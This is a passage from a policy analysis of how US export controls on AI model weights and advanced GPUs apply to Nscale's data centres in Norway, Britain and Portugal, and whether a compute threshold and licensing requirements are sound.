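| The encrypted file travels to Narvik and sits on Nscale's drives | No | No | No |
| The developer sends the key and the server decrypts the weights | Probably, to Norway | No, if the site met the security conditions; otherwise yes | No |
| The technician could log in and read the weights but does not | No release | No | No |
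| The technician reads the weights as part of the job | Yes, in effect to Norway | Probably not, for a permanent employee | No |
| The developer copies the weights from Narvik to Sines | A re-export to Portugal | No, if Sines met the security conditions; otherwise yes | No |
| Somebody sends the weights to a company in China | A re-export to China | Yes | Not for the weights as such, but possibly because of the recipient or the use |

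Decryption is the hardest case to classify. BIS wrote its definition of "release" for information that people view, and a GPU can use weights for months without anyone looking at them, so decryption may not count as a release. But 4E091 was meant to control where advanced weights were stored, and decryption leaves a usable copy in Norway. A cautious developer would have treated providing the key as the export and made sure the licence exception applied.

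The exception would probably have been available. The developer is American and Nscale's parent is English, so both met the headquarters requirement. Nscale has published little about its controls at the Narvik site, so it is unknown whether the site would have met the security requirements.

The technician's employment status would have mattered too. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the 2025 rule placed no restrictions on releases to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the low-risk group. That might not have covered a Polish contractor on a three-month job, because Poland was outside the group and the contractor was not a permanent employee. Nordscale Operations plans to use outside contractors at Narvik, so under the old rule someone would have had to check their contracts and nationalities before giving them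 logins.

Present law does not require anyone to make those checks to protect the weights. If the technician stole the model, the developer would rely on Norwegian trade secret law and the criminal law. The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because 4E091, now removed, was also the only entry that covered closed weights going to China. The general bans on supplying blacklisted companies and military users remain, and a developer that deliberately sent a frontier model to China could expect BIS to intervene.

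### Can the GPUs go to Britain and Norway?

BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip made for data centres falls under the strictest control at 4,800. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP

That is more than twelve times the limit. The EAR also apply to these chips when they are shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Norway, because their makers use American technology. According to Morrison Foerster, this provision still applies worldwide under the November rule.

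Under the 2025 rule, Nscale could have used the licence exception for chips at Narvik and Loughton, because its headquarters and both sites were in the low-risk group. As the chips' owner, it would have had to sign a one-off certificate promising not to pass them to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies to train a model above the threshold, without BIS's permission. The exporter had to send this certificate to BIS when a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 4,200 GB300s. Microsoft's order of 52,000 for Narvik is about twelve times that.

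Nscale would have had much more difficulty at Sines, in Portugal. It might have applied for approved status, but approved companies from the low-risk group could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside it. The roughly 78,600 GPUs planned for Sines are 17% of the 461,000 that Nscale had active or under contract in August 2026, so the company would have needed special permission or a smaller project.

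Neither Britain nor Norway is currently on any list of countries for which advanced chips need a licence, but some conditions still apply to the chips after delivery. If Nscale's creditors sold servers from Narvik to a buyer in China, the creditors would need a licence for the GPUs inside, whoever owned them by then.

The new control on remote access could affect Norway sooner. It applies when companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent get more than 12 million TPP from one data centre, or from several that work as a single network:

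12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

That is fewer than three racks. Nscale's Glomfjord site, intended for the Chinese company ByteDance, would almost certainly exceed the limit. Commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos on a social media app, are exempt. If ByteDance used Glomfjord only for that, Nscale might not need a licence. If ByteDance trained a large language model there, Nscale or its suppliers would probably need one, and BIS would decide case by case. Data centres that provided this much computing power before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

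Microsoft, the tenant at Narvik, is American, so the lease does not trigger the control. But Microsoft could still rent those machines to a Chinese company through Azure, and BIS's wording covers indirect access. Nscale therefore has a reason to ask Microsoft for a promise about its customers, even though Nscale may never see their names.

### Was 10^26 operations the right threshold?

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per weight for each fragment of text. If the illustrative two-trillion-weight model used all its weights every time, it would cross the threshold after about 8.3 trillion fragments:

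10^26 ÷ (6 × 2,000,000,000,000) ≈ 8.3 trillion

Many recent models use only some of their weights to process each fragment of text. If this model used a tenth of them, it could be trained on 83 trillion fragments before reaching the same total. Both versions would be 2 TB files, but the second might well be better because it could be trained on far more text. The threshold measured the computation used in training, which is only loosely related to what a thief would gain from the weights.

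Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The 2025 rule would not have covered these models. Kaplan also said that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high, so an official relying on them might have thought the rule applied.

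BIS allowed for the threshold to become out of date, but only by exempting more closed models. According to Perkins Coie, 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This floor could rise as open models improved, but it could not extend the control to a model that was unusually capable for the amount of computation used to train it.

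A computation threshold still has some merits. Before training starts, a developer can calculate whether a model will exceed it, and the result is harder to dispute than a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Officials can also judge models individually, as they did in June 2026, which catches capable models trained with less computation but gives companies little warning. A better rule might use computation to decide which models to test and base any restriction on the results, though BIS would have to set the threshold for testing well below 10^26 and keep revising it.

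### Should weights sent to allies need permission?

In 2025 BIS argued that storing an advanced model abroad raises the risk of theft, even when the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally with good export controls. It had seen reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it thought weights were riskier than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. A licence requirement would have let BIS set security conditions before the weights were sent abroad.

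Those conditions are the strongest part of the case. No published contract or official document sets a minimum standard for protecting weights at Narvik, and neither Norwegian nor British law sets one specifically for model weights. The licence exception would in effect have set one for every closed model above the threshold. Developers already have a strong interest in protecting their models, but a theft could also harm people who have no say in the contracts, so a government can reasonably want more security than the companies would choose.

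BIS also recognised part of the case against requiring licences. American developers may need to keep models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and licensing delays would make that harder. Britain and Norway might respond by relying more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Kessler said the Trump administration wanted to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nvidia also opposed the 2025 rule, though it had a commercial interest in selling more chips.

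Another objection is that the country where weights are stored is a poor guide to the risk. A thief who breaks into a badly guarded server in Texas gets the same file as one who breaks into a server in Narvik, and an export rule does nothing to prevent the theft in Texas. Export rules can also do little once a developer has published its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can then work only at other chokepoints.

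A licensing system might also be challenged on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building protections into any licensing system. Such a challenge seems weaker from a company moving secret weights to servers it rents than from one that wants to publish them, since the first company is not trying to communicate the weights to anyone.

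For Britain and Norway, the security conditions look more useful than the licence. Officials would probably have approved nearly every transfer to companies there, so the licence requirement would mostly have added paperwork. A common security standard for the most capable closed models, whether they were in Texas, Essex or Narvik, would address the risk more directly. BIS could require it abroad through the EAR, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to require it in the United States.
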